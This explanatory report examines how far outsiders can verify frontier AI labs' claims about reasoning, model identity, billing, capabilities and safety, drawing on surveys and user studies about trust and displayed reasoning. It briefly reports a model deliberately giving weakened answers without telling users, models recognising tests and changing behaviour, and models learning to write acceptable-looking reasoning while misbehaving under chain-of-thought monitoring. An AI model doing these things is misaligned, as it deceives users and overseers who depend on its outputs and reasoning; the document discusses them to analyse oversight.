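# Public Trust in Frontier AI Labs and How Their Claims About Safety and Reasoning Can Be Verified

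## What AI companies claim and what outsiders can see

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to their models and describe them in launch posts, documentation for programmers, the usage figures behind each bill, and system cards, which are reports published with a new model about its abilities, tests and risks. A hospital choosing software or a legislator drafting a rule usually has to start from those descriptions. The models run on the companies' own computers, and much of what happens there is hidden from outsiders.

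Outsiders can check some of these descriptions fully, some partly and some not at all. Knowing what a customer sends a model and what the model sends back helps to show which are which.

### From prompt to bill

Business customers mostly reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider serving the model. The provider is either the lab itself or a reseller. Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and providers bill by the token.

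Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, uses the example of asking a model for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The customer's software sends the question to an endpoint (one address of the API), along with the name of the model it wants and a few settings, such as how much effort the model should spend. The customer knows what the request contains but can't see what the provider's servers do with it. For some models, separate AI systems called classifiers screen the request and can send it to a different model. The reply includes a model name, but the provider's server writes that name.

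Before it answers, a reasoning model works through the problem in a text called a chain of thought. It may restate the question, try an approach, check an intermediate result and give up on a path that fails. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for GPT-5.5, puts the length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI does not show customers the raw text. Anthropic offers no setting that returns it either, and says this is to prevent misuse. Hidden reasoning is a chain of thought that the provider withholds.

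Customers can instead get a reasoning summary, a shortened account of the hidden text. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives it. For the divisor question, the summary gives three lines of Euclid's algorithm: 1071 is twice 462 plus 147, 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand, but a customer cannot check whether it matches the hidden text, which might have contained a wrong turn or a lucky guess. On Anthropic's newer models, the API returns an empty field unless the customer requests a summary, and OpenAI and Google also supply summaries only on request.

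Anthropic sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning along with the summary or the empty field. The customer's software stores the copy and sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's servers can decrypt the copy, but the customer can't read it, even though it is the best evidence of how the model reached its answer.

The customer sees the answer in full but is also billed for the hidden reasoning. In a sample usage record published by OpenAI, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so about 86 percent of the output billed in that example is text the customer never sees. If the reasoning uses up the customer's length limit, OpenAI can charge for a request that produced no visible answer. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning rather than the summary, and warns that the billed token count will not match the count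 in the response. At $50 per million output tokens, Anthropic's June 2026 price for its model Claude Fable 5, a thousand hidden tokens cost only five cents, but a company that sends millions of requests will still want to know that the count is right.

### Five kinds of claim

AI companies make five kinds of public claims: how the model reasoned, which model answered, how much work the provider billed for, what the model can do, and how safe the model and the company's practices are. Each kind relies on different evidence, and a problem with one is little reason to doubt another.

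Customers rely on claims about **how the model reasoned**, even though these can look like minor technical details. Anthropic tells developers that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the model's thinking. A customer who reads a summary to find out why the model gave an answer needs that claim to be true. The customer also needs the chain of thought itself to state what actually led the model to its answer, which researchers call faithfulness.

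Customers can't always be sure **which model answered**, because a provider can serve a different or altered model from the one it told them to expect. This is called model substitution, and companies sometimes do it openly. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said that people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. It therefore used classifiers to redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one) to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, and reported that more than 95 percent of sessions had no requests redirected.

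That promise covered only the handover. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, recounts that Fable 5 at first also gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building highly capable AI, without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the system card. After developers and researchers objected sharply, the company changed the policy so that Fable 5 would refuse such requests or pass them to the weaker model, and would notify the user in both cases. Until then, a customer who relied on the notices would have mistaken a degraded answer for the best Fable 5 could do.

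Google's 2026 documentation for its Gemini models gives an example of a claim about **how much work the provider billed**. Google prices each response by the sum of its output tokens and thinking tokens, and the API reports the number of thinking tokens in a separate field. Google says it charges for the full thoughts but returns only a summary. Each reported number is therefore a new claim by Google, and customers can't check it because they don't have the full text to count.

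Claims about **what the model can do** get the most publicity. In its launch post, Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, and that a whole team would have needed over two months to do it by hand. Outsiders cannot rerun the job because the codebase is Stripe's. They can do more to check Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 has the best results on nearly all tested benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, put Fable 5 at the top of its overall index, which supports Anthropic's claim. The firm also ranked it 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have refused or admitted ignorance. That ranking matters to buyers who want a model for looking up facts, though it does not refute anything in the launch post.

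The last kind of claim is about **how safe the model and the company's practices are**. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 has a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deception or going along with a user's misuse, similar to that of Opus 4.8. It inferred this from its own automated assessment of Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Outsiders can see that a model has not been released, but the reason for the delay is harder to see, and they cannot see the monitoring at all.

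### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argued in *What we don't understand about trust* that calls for institutions to rebuild trust are misdirected, because trust is given by other people. Such calls are also a common response to doubts about AI companies' claims. On O'Neill's argument, a company can work only on its own trustworthiness and on the evidence for it. More trust is also not always better. O'Neill mentions the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and placed their savings with him. The proper aim, on this view, is for people to place and refuse trust intelligently.

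O'Neill judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability in a particular task. One may trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Asking whether people trust OpenAI is therefore not very useful unless the question specifies what they trust it to do. A lab's statements about its prices may deserve much more trust than its statements about how its model will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

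A lab can also be sincere and still overestimate its own tests, as some of O'Neill's friends do with their own abilities. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a model may recognize a test and change its behavior, so that the results overstate or understate how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. A lab could report such results honestly and still be wrong, so asking for evidence does not mean accusing it of lying.

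O'Neill's argument in her Reith Lectures for the BBC, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), suggests that AI companies cannot solve this problem simply by publishing more. Openness can produce more material than anyone can sort, and it does not by itself stop deception. Readers need to be able to trace a particular statement to its source and check it in some way. O'Neill observed that people who cannot check a source may say they distrust it and still rely on it. A long system card therefore adds to well-placed trust only to the extent that readers can test something in it. O'Neill also warned that institutions adapt to whatever indicator others judge them by, as when schools choose the examination board with the easier papers. Labs whose customers compare them by benchmark scores face a similar temptation.

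O'Neill's example of good evidence is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to believe it. An AI company does something similar when it makes a statement that others could show to be false.

### What makes a claim verifiable

The idea of judging AI companies by such claims goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of a 2019 workshop and had many authors from OpenAI, Google, universities and research institutes. By then, many AI companies had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the companies acted on them. The report points out that airline passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that support air safety, not because of the manufacturer's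 publicity about safety.

Brundage and colleagues wanted people's confidence in a claim to be proportional to the evidence for it. Without such evidence, they expected people to trust or reject claims blindly, and so to use AI too much or too little. Proportional confidence can mean trusting a claim more, since someone who dismisses every benchmark score as marketing is ignoring results that independent testers have reproduced or could reproduce. But when only the company has the evidence, proportional confidence means trusting the claim less than the company would like.

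The report defines verifiable claims as statements precise enough to be falsifiable, for which evidence and arguments can bear on how likely they are to be true. This is looser than verification in mathematics or software engineering, where the goal is proof. The report is also concerned throughout with whether parties other than the developer can assess the claim. Put together, this gives three conditions:

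- the claim is precise;
- some possible evidence would refute it;
- someone other than the claimant can obtain that evidence.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage and colleagues, lists typical claims by AI companies, some of which are easier to check than others. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" refers to a document, and a breach of that document would refute the claim. A promise to act in line with society's interests sets no specific standard, so almost any conduct could pass as keeping it. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation make broad claims easier to check. They break a claim such as "this plant is safe" into subclaims, attach evidence to each, and explain how the evidence supports the overall claim. Regulators can then challenge a single step. The report drew on this method for AI.

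The report also gives a competitive reason for making claims verifiable. A lab that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners on safety has some reason to do the same, for fear of falling behind. That pressure would ease if labs could check one another. The report acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified, and that a company whose claims all check out may still hold bad values or offer no recourse to the people it harms.

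The examples from 2026 meet the three conditions to very different degrees. Anthropic's statement that summaries preserve the key ideas is imprecise, since nobody has said which ideas are key. A more precise version might be that the summary never omits a step on which the answer depends. The hidden text could refute that claim, but only Anthropic can read that text. The promise to notify users when another model takes over is precise. A single answer from Opus 4.8 without a notice would refute it, and a customer could in principle find one if they could tell the two models apart by their output. Google's token count is an exact number, and it fails only because outsiders lack access to the evidence needed to check it.

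OpenAI's statement about monitoring is also precise because of the word "all". A single unmonitored internal deployment with tools would disprove it. Testing through the API could not reveal such a deployment. Finding it would require an audit, an assessment by an outside party with access to information that is not public. The public must then rely on the auditor instead. O'Neill raised the same difficulty about auditors, examiners and the police, and thought it had no complete answer because every guarantee ultimately depends on someone people have to trust.

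## How far people trust AI companies, and why they rely on them anyway

O'Neill observed that people may say they distrust a source and still rely on it, which fits AI in the United States fairly well. Surveys from 2026 show low trust in AI and in the people who run AI companies, while use keeps growing. These surveys are easy to misread because pollsters ask about different things. Someone can doubt what a chatbot tells them without having any opinion of the company that built it, or like the product while distrusting the company's chief executive.

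### What Americans trust and distrust

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults published on September 30, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29 percent chose "not so much" and 45 percent chose "none at all"). Another 21 percent had some trust, and 3 percent had a lot.

CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people about nine prominent AI executives, and for each one, a majority did not trust them to act responsibly. Distrust ranged from 65 percent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 percent for Alex Karp of Palantir, according to bb.lv's *ИИ не завоевал доверия людей, а его создатели — тем более* (2026), a Russian-language news report. It was about 75 percent for both Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The respondents were 18 to 34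 years old, according to Realtid's *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron*, a Swedish article. In other surveys, the youngest adults are less trusting than average, so these figures may overstate distrust among all adults.

Opinions of the companies themselves are less settled. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents the results of a survey of 1,048 US adults by the research firm Morning Consult on May 6, 2026. Respondents marked the statements they agreed with from a list about US AI companies. Twelve percent agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. Thirteen percent agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, while 33 percent agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. These results are poor for the companies,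 but in each pair, most respondents marked neither statement, so the 12 percent figure doesn't mean that the other 88 percent think the leaders lack credibility.

Morning Consult also asks people every day whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing", and these results are more favorable. Across ten leading AI brands, the share of Americans who trust a brand exceeded the share who distrust it by an average of 8.5 percentage points in April 2026, down from about 12 in October 2025. For ChatGPT alone, the gap was 18 points. Around three quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, and 44 percent had none of OpenAI. People seem to judge a familiar product more kindly than "AI companies" or their leaders, and many have never thought about the lab whose claims they depend on.

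Gallup and Bentley University asked people how much they trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent trusted them "a lot" or "some", down from 31 percent in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 to 20 percent. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it, so the result is weak evidence about trust in the labs.

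Trust in what AI produces is lower still. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between March 19 and 23, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, and asked how much of the time they think they can trust the information AI generates. Three percent answered almost all of the time, 18 percent most of the time, 49 percent only some of the time and 27 percent hardly ever. The results in April 2025 were about the same.

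### Who people want to check the companies

Americans agree much more on outside checks. Quinnipiac University's September poll found 86 percent in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This result is more convincing because the question mentioned a drawback, and people tend to support safety measures when none is mentioned. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published in July by the polling firm Verasight, found 89 percent in favor of independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share in favor of making companies disclose their safety test results. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

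People also prefer independent experts to the government or AI companies for safety testing. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a Gallup survey in which 72 percent wanted independent experts to run safety tests, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for each company.

Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, the US government or Anthropic. Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. More people had an opinion when Verasight asked about safety disputes in general rather than this one. Forty-nine percent wanted the government to have the final say, 16 percent wanted the companies to, and 35 percent were unsure.

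When Morning Consult asked who can be trusted to use AI responsibly, distrust outweighed trust by 28 points for the federal government and by 14 points for AI companies. This result is compatible with the preference for government, because a person can expect the government to misuse AI and still prefer it to a company as the judge of that company's own product.

### Other countries

American distrust is unusual internationally. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Worldwide, 59 percent agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent a year earlier, although 52 percent said the products made them nervous. In the United States, 31 percent said they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country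 in the survey, compared with 54 percent globally and 81 percent in Singapore. People who expect their government to check companies may have less reason to worry about whether the companies' own claims are accurate.

Laughlin found that ChatGPT's net trust, the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it, was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, net trust rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which the report gives changes and fell in the other three, the United States, Canada and Australia. Laughlin concludes that distrust of AI is almost entirely an English-speaking problem. The changes in trust support this better than the current levels do, since net trust was lower in Sweden and the Netherlands, at about 10 points each, than in the United States.

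By contrast, Realtid reports that worldwide trust in AI fell from 61 percent in 2019 to 49 percent in the latest Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm. Both trends could be real, because Edelman asks about AI as a whole and Morning Consult asks about a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

### Why people rely on what they distrust

In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 51 percent of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 percent in April 2025. One in five had used it for medical advice. Only 21 percent trusted its information most or almost all of the time, so at least 30 percent had used AI for research without trusting it that much. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking".

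That contradiction is partly only apparent. A person who trusts AI "only some of the time" can sensibly ask it for ideas, or for facts that are easy to look up. The poll also asked whether people had ever used AI for a given purpose, so a single attempt would count. People rely on AI only when they act on an answer they have not checked, which they might do for several reasons.

**Checking takes effort.** Suppose an answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost the user $20. A check that catches every error is then worth $2 on average, or four minutes for someone who values their time at $30 an hour. Many answers take longer than that to verify, so accepting them unchecked can be reasonable even for a person who expects some to be wrong. But the calculation depends on knowing the error rate, and a user who takes that rate from the company's own benchmark scores is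 relying on the company for both the answer and the estimate of how often it is wrong.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots, most of them with ChatGPT-style assistants on public platforms. When an answer contained a claim or recommendation they could check, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of their replies and carried on in the rest. Some of those who carried on may have checked elsewhere, since the records do not include web searches or clicks on sources. The study also counted "Are you sure?" as checking, although that only asks the same chatbot again. An AI classifier labeled the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified.

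The answers gave users little to check. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9 percent of answers appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33 percent included a written web address. Readers who wanted to check a claim like "experts recommend" would usually have had to find the source themselves.

Habits also differ between people. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports on 77 participants who did three tasks with a chatbot into which researchers had inserted plausible false information. Participants who absorbed less of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying the chatbot's response, while those who absorbed more kept going back to the chatbot's text.

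**The alternatives are often no easier to check.** A customer who doubts one lab's account of its safety tests can switch to another lab, but must then rely on that lab's account of its own tests. Employees may not get to choose which tool they use. People can also do without AI, but many find it useful.

People may rely on AI because its past answers were helpful. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 57 percent of Americans considered AI bad for society, yet 50 percent considered it good for them personally. In the Gallup survey by Vigers and Lall, 46 percent of people who use AI trusted it at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31 percent of all adults. The survey cannot show whether good experiences build trust or trusting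 people are more willing to try AI.

Experience can also mislead. A programmer who has run a hundred working scripts from a model has good evidence about its next script, because a broken script usually fails visibly. Those scripts are much weaker evidence about the model's tax advice, where a mistake might not surface for years. O'Neill's point about the schoolteacher and the minibus also applies to a model that answers both kinds of question in the same confident prose.

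**Some advice is a credence good.** Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can see the color of a coat before buying it and can judge a tin of soup after eating it. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them, or can judge only at great expense. Car repair is the usual example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Because the mechanic who diagnosed the fault also sold the repair, a dishonest mechanic can sell an unnecessary part and still leave the customer as satisfied as an honest one would.

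Much AI advice is hard to judge even after someone has followed it. Someone who settles a lawsuit on a chatbot's advice will never find out what would have happened at trial. A patient who follows its suggestion and recovers might have recovered anyway. Other AI products are easier to judge, though this can depend on the customer. A translation, for example, is hard to judge for someone who doesn't read both languages.

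A lab's safety claims are an even clearer case. If a lab reports that it tested a model thoroughly and no disaster follows, the tests may have been good or the lab may have been lucky. Customers who can't tell good testing from bad won't reward the lab that spends more on it, which weakens the commercial reason to do it well. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*, an opinion article, compares AI with vaccines and genetically modified food. Most people can't evaluate a clinical trial or a safety claim about machine learning, so they judge the institutions that develop and regulate the technology. This would explain the strong support for independent safety standards, because an independent expert, like a second mechanic, can check work that most people can't judge themselves.

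### Whether seeing the reasoning makes people too trusting

AI companies offer users an apparent solution to this problem. The model can explain its answer, and many products display a chain of thought or a summary of it. That text may not accurately report how the model reached the answer, and even an accurate account would help users only if it made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Several experiments have tested whether explanations do this.

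In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of explanations. They registered their plan in advance and gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without clickable sources. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer, not a record of the model's reasoning.

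Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Participants who saw an explanation, sources or both also reported more confidence in their own answers and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Kim and colleagues also found that explanations helped when they made a mistake visible. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with no explanation.

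*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) directly tested how displayed reasoning affects people's judgments of AI answers. High school graduates judged answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow the text but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material beside the answers.

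| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures don't support this for chains of thought. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly as many wrong ones, so they judged answers better overall. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four points. Each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so even the seven-point improvement from arguments on both sides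 could easily be due to chance.

More worryingly, participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, and the actual chain of thought in only 56.5 percent. Yet a different model wrote the argument afterwards and had no part in producing the answer. When people found the chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, although half of all the answers in the study were wrong.

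Readers notice some kinds of flawed reasoning much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI system's moral judgment of one situation, presented in a picture and a short text, together with the system's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some contained an error the researchers had planted. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69.0 percent of readers reported an error, compared with 66.3 percent when it included invented details and only 39.4 percent when it left out an important step. Even with sound reasoning, 15.5 percent reported an error, so some of the apparent detections were probably guesses.

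Visible errors reduced trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the system was 3.23 after sound reasoning, 2.86 after reasoning with a missing step, 2.33 after a contradiction and 2.22 after an invented detail. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording such as "definitely" or "it is evident that" cut by roughly 40 percent the odds that a reader would report an error, but it didn't change reported trust. Park and colleagues had no group that saw the judgment without reasoning, so their study can't show whether displaying reasoning does more good than harm.

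A visible chain of thought may also prompt doubt. In the user study for *ReTrace* (2025), a tool for displaying chains of thought, some participants became more doubtful after seeing the model repeatedly hesitate and recheck itself. Most of the others became more confident because they felt they understood the reasoning better. The questions were easy to verify and nearly everyone judged them correctly, so the study is weak evidence about hard cases. Biswas and Lin found that in real conversations where people were looking for information, visible reasoning tended to be associated with open disagreement more than with requests for evidence. Their study was observational, so the reasoning may not have caused the disagreement.

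Together, the experiments suggest that readers can use a model's reasoning to catch contradictions and fabrications, particularly when they know something about the subject, but are much worse at noticing omissions. This is a narrower worry than the claim that reasoning makes people gullible. It applies to summaries of hidden reasoning because someone else has already decided what to leave out.

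## Reading the reasoning a company chooses to show

A model's developer mostly determines whether readers see its full chain of thought, a summary or nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full text for the models they sell. Several other developers show it for their open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### Who shows what

The companies publish their policies on showing reasoning in guides for developers. OpenAI's guide covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. Google's *Gemini thinking* covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. For open-weight models, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a paper about a tool for finding errors in chains of thought, lists what several developers return. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out the policy for its own open-weight models.

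| Models | What the API returns by default | The most a customer can request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | No readable reasoning | Summary |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and newer Claude models | Empty field | Summary |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier Claude 4 models | Summary, if thinking is on | Summary |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | No readable reasoning | Summary |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Mistral's Magistral, gpt-oss | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning |

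*When the Chain Breaks* also lists Claude Opus 4 as returning raw reasoning through the API, but Anthropic's documentation contradicts this. OpenAI may require customers to verify their organization before they can get even summaries of the reasoning from its latest models. It asks companies that host gpt-oss to return the raw reasoning by default, but says its own hosted models won't offer this "for the time being".

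The practice of hiding reasoning goes back to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, September 12, 2024) included several full chains of thought as a demonstration, but announced that users would see only a summary written by a model. At first, API customers did not get even a summary, though they paid for the reasoning tokens.

Anthropic started out more open. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, written for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return a summary. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic also stopped sending the summary by default, explaining that answers start arriving sooner without it.

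### How a summary is made

A model's reasoning is ordinary text. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) uses gpt-oss to show how it is separated from the answer. The model writes its reasoning first, then its answer, with markers between them. Software on the server uses these markers to split the output into two streams. With an open-weight model, the customer can read both. Ronacher presumes that with a closed model, a simple second model redacts and summarizes the reasoning before the customer sees it, which fits Anthropic's account of its own summaries.

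OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The answer is one short sentence, while the summary runs to about 75 words. Written in the first person, it reads like someone thinking aloud about keeping the answer brief and perhaps mentioning Parisian art and culture. A reader can't tell whether the reasoning model considered mentioning art and culture or the summarizer added that thought.

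Anthropic and Google can both send a summary of the reasoning in pieces while the model is still working, which is convenient for someone waiting. But pieces written before the reasoning has finished can't reflect which steps the answer will depend on. Anthropic says that on Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of a summary are more detailed than the rest.

### Why the customer receives an encrypted copy

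The encrypted copy lets the model continue its earlier reasoning in a later request. Google describes one version of its API as stateless, which means the model processes each request without access to its reasoning from earlier ones. Suppose a customer asks for the weather in Paris. The model reasons about the question, requests a forecast from the customer's software, and stops. When the software sends back "20°C, sunny", the model can pick up its earlier reasoning only if someone has kept it.

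A provider can store that reasoning itself or give it to the customer to send back. OpenAI lets customers choose, and sends the encrypted copy to those who turn off storage or have an agreement that OpenAI will keep none of their data. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the feature as useful for customers who can't let the company keep a record of the conversation. Anthropic always sends the encrypted copy, and also uses it to check that Claude wrote the reasoning the customer sends back.

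Both companies have recently limited what customers can do with these copies. OpenAI discards the reasoning if the customer switches to a different family of models or a weaker model partway through a conversation. From GPT-6.2 on, it also discards the reasoning if the customer edits an earlier part of the conversation. OpenAI describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can use the reasoning those two models produce, and only in the account that produced it or a linked one. These limits can inconvenience honest customers, such as a programmer who loses the model's reasoning by correcting an earlier tool result.

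### The reasons for hiding reasoning

A chain of thought is especially useful for distillation because a rival can train its model on the reasoning as well as the answer. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning shows which methods the model tried, where they failed and how it recovered. DeepSeek showed the value of such reasoning when it trained a Qwen model on output from DeepSeek-R1 and released the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

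In 2024, OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding its models' reasoning, and that reason best explains its current policy. The company lets anyone read the reasoning of gpt-oss, whose weights rivals can already download, but withholds the reasoning of the models it sells. Hiding the reasoning does not fully prevent distillation, because a rival can still train on the answers. Competitive advantage is also a much weaker reason to hide the reasoning from an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality than from a competitor.

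Labs also hide reasoning because it can contain harmful or private material. In 2024 OpenAI said it did not want users to see an "unaligned" chain of thought, and it later told developers that it shows reasoning only in summary "for safety". The concern is reasonable, because a model might work through part of a recipe for a poison before refusing to give it, and showing the raw reasoning would reveal that part. A bank's customer service chatbot might also repeat the bank's confidential instructions or details from another customer's records in its reasoning.

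These risks justify removing dangerous or private passages, but they don't obviously justify hiding all of the reasoning. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic returned the model's full thinking except for passages that safety systems had redacted. A lab could reasonably have become stricter since then, because no filter catches every dangerous or private passage and a mistake could do more harm with today's more capable models. But that is a weak reason to withhold the reasoning behind someone's tax calculation.

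OpenAI's most interesting argument for hiding the raw chain of thought is about monitoring. A lab could read the chain of thought to catch a model that is, for example, trying to manipulate the user, but this works only if the model writes freely. If OpenAI trained the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users, the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while still misbehaving. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the chain of thought in these ways, and that it did not want to show users the unpolished text.

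The last step does not follow by itself, because a company could show the text without training on people's reactions to it. A better argument is that hiding the reasoning reduces the commercial pressure to clean it up. If users posted embarrassing passages, the company would have a reason to remove such material, and the cleaned text might no longer reveal the behavior the monitor is meant to detect.

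But hiding the reasoning also prevents outsiders from checking whether the lab has kept its promise to leave the text alone. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes monitoring of reasoning as one of several layers of protection. The public can neither run such a monitor on the hidden text nor see what OpenAI's own monitor misses. The argument supports leaving the reasoning unpolished much more strongly than it supports hiding it from everyone outside the company.

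### What customers and researchers lose

OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and said it had tried to partly make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the hidden text in its answer. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who builds software on these models, called it a big step backwards to run a complex prompt and not see key details of how the model handled it.

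McCanna's *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes the same problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. McCanna opened a session log to inspect the model's reasoning and found only an encrypted string of 600 characters. According to McCanna, getting the full text requires an enterprise agreement with Anthropic.

Debugging is the most immediate use for the missing text. Google advises developers who get an unexpected answer to study the summary and see how the model broke down the task. But the version of Google's *Gemini thinking* for its newer Interactions API lists three cases in which the summary may be empty: the model did little reasoning, the customer turned summaries off, or the reasoning involved content such as images.

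Developers have reported less predictable gaps. *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer's post on a Google forum, describes how summaries from Gemini 3 Pro Preview suddenly stopped for requests that had previously returned them. On OpenAI's forum, JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one of the summary settings had stopped working, and a reply acknowledged that the documentation seemed inconsistent. In another thread on that forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply giving the company's internal position called missing summaries "known and expected" for some requests, particularly those that let the model use tools. A record may matter most for those requests, since a model with tools can delete a file or send an email.

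Accountability may require a lawyer or public official who relies on a model to explain a decision to the person it affects. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They asked it to predict whether the court had found a violation and to write a legal assessment in its answer.

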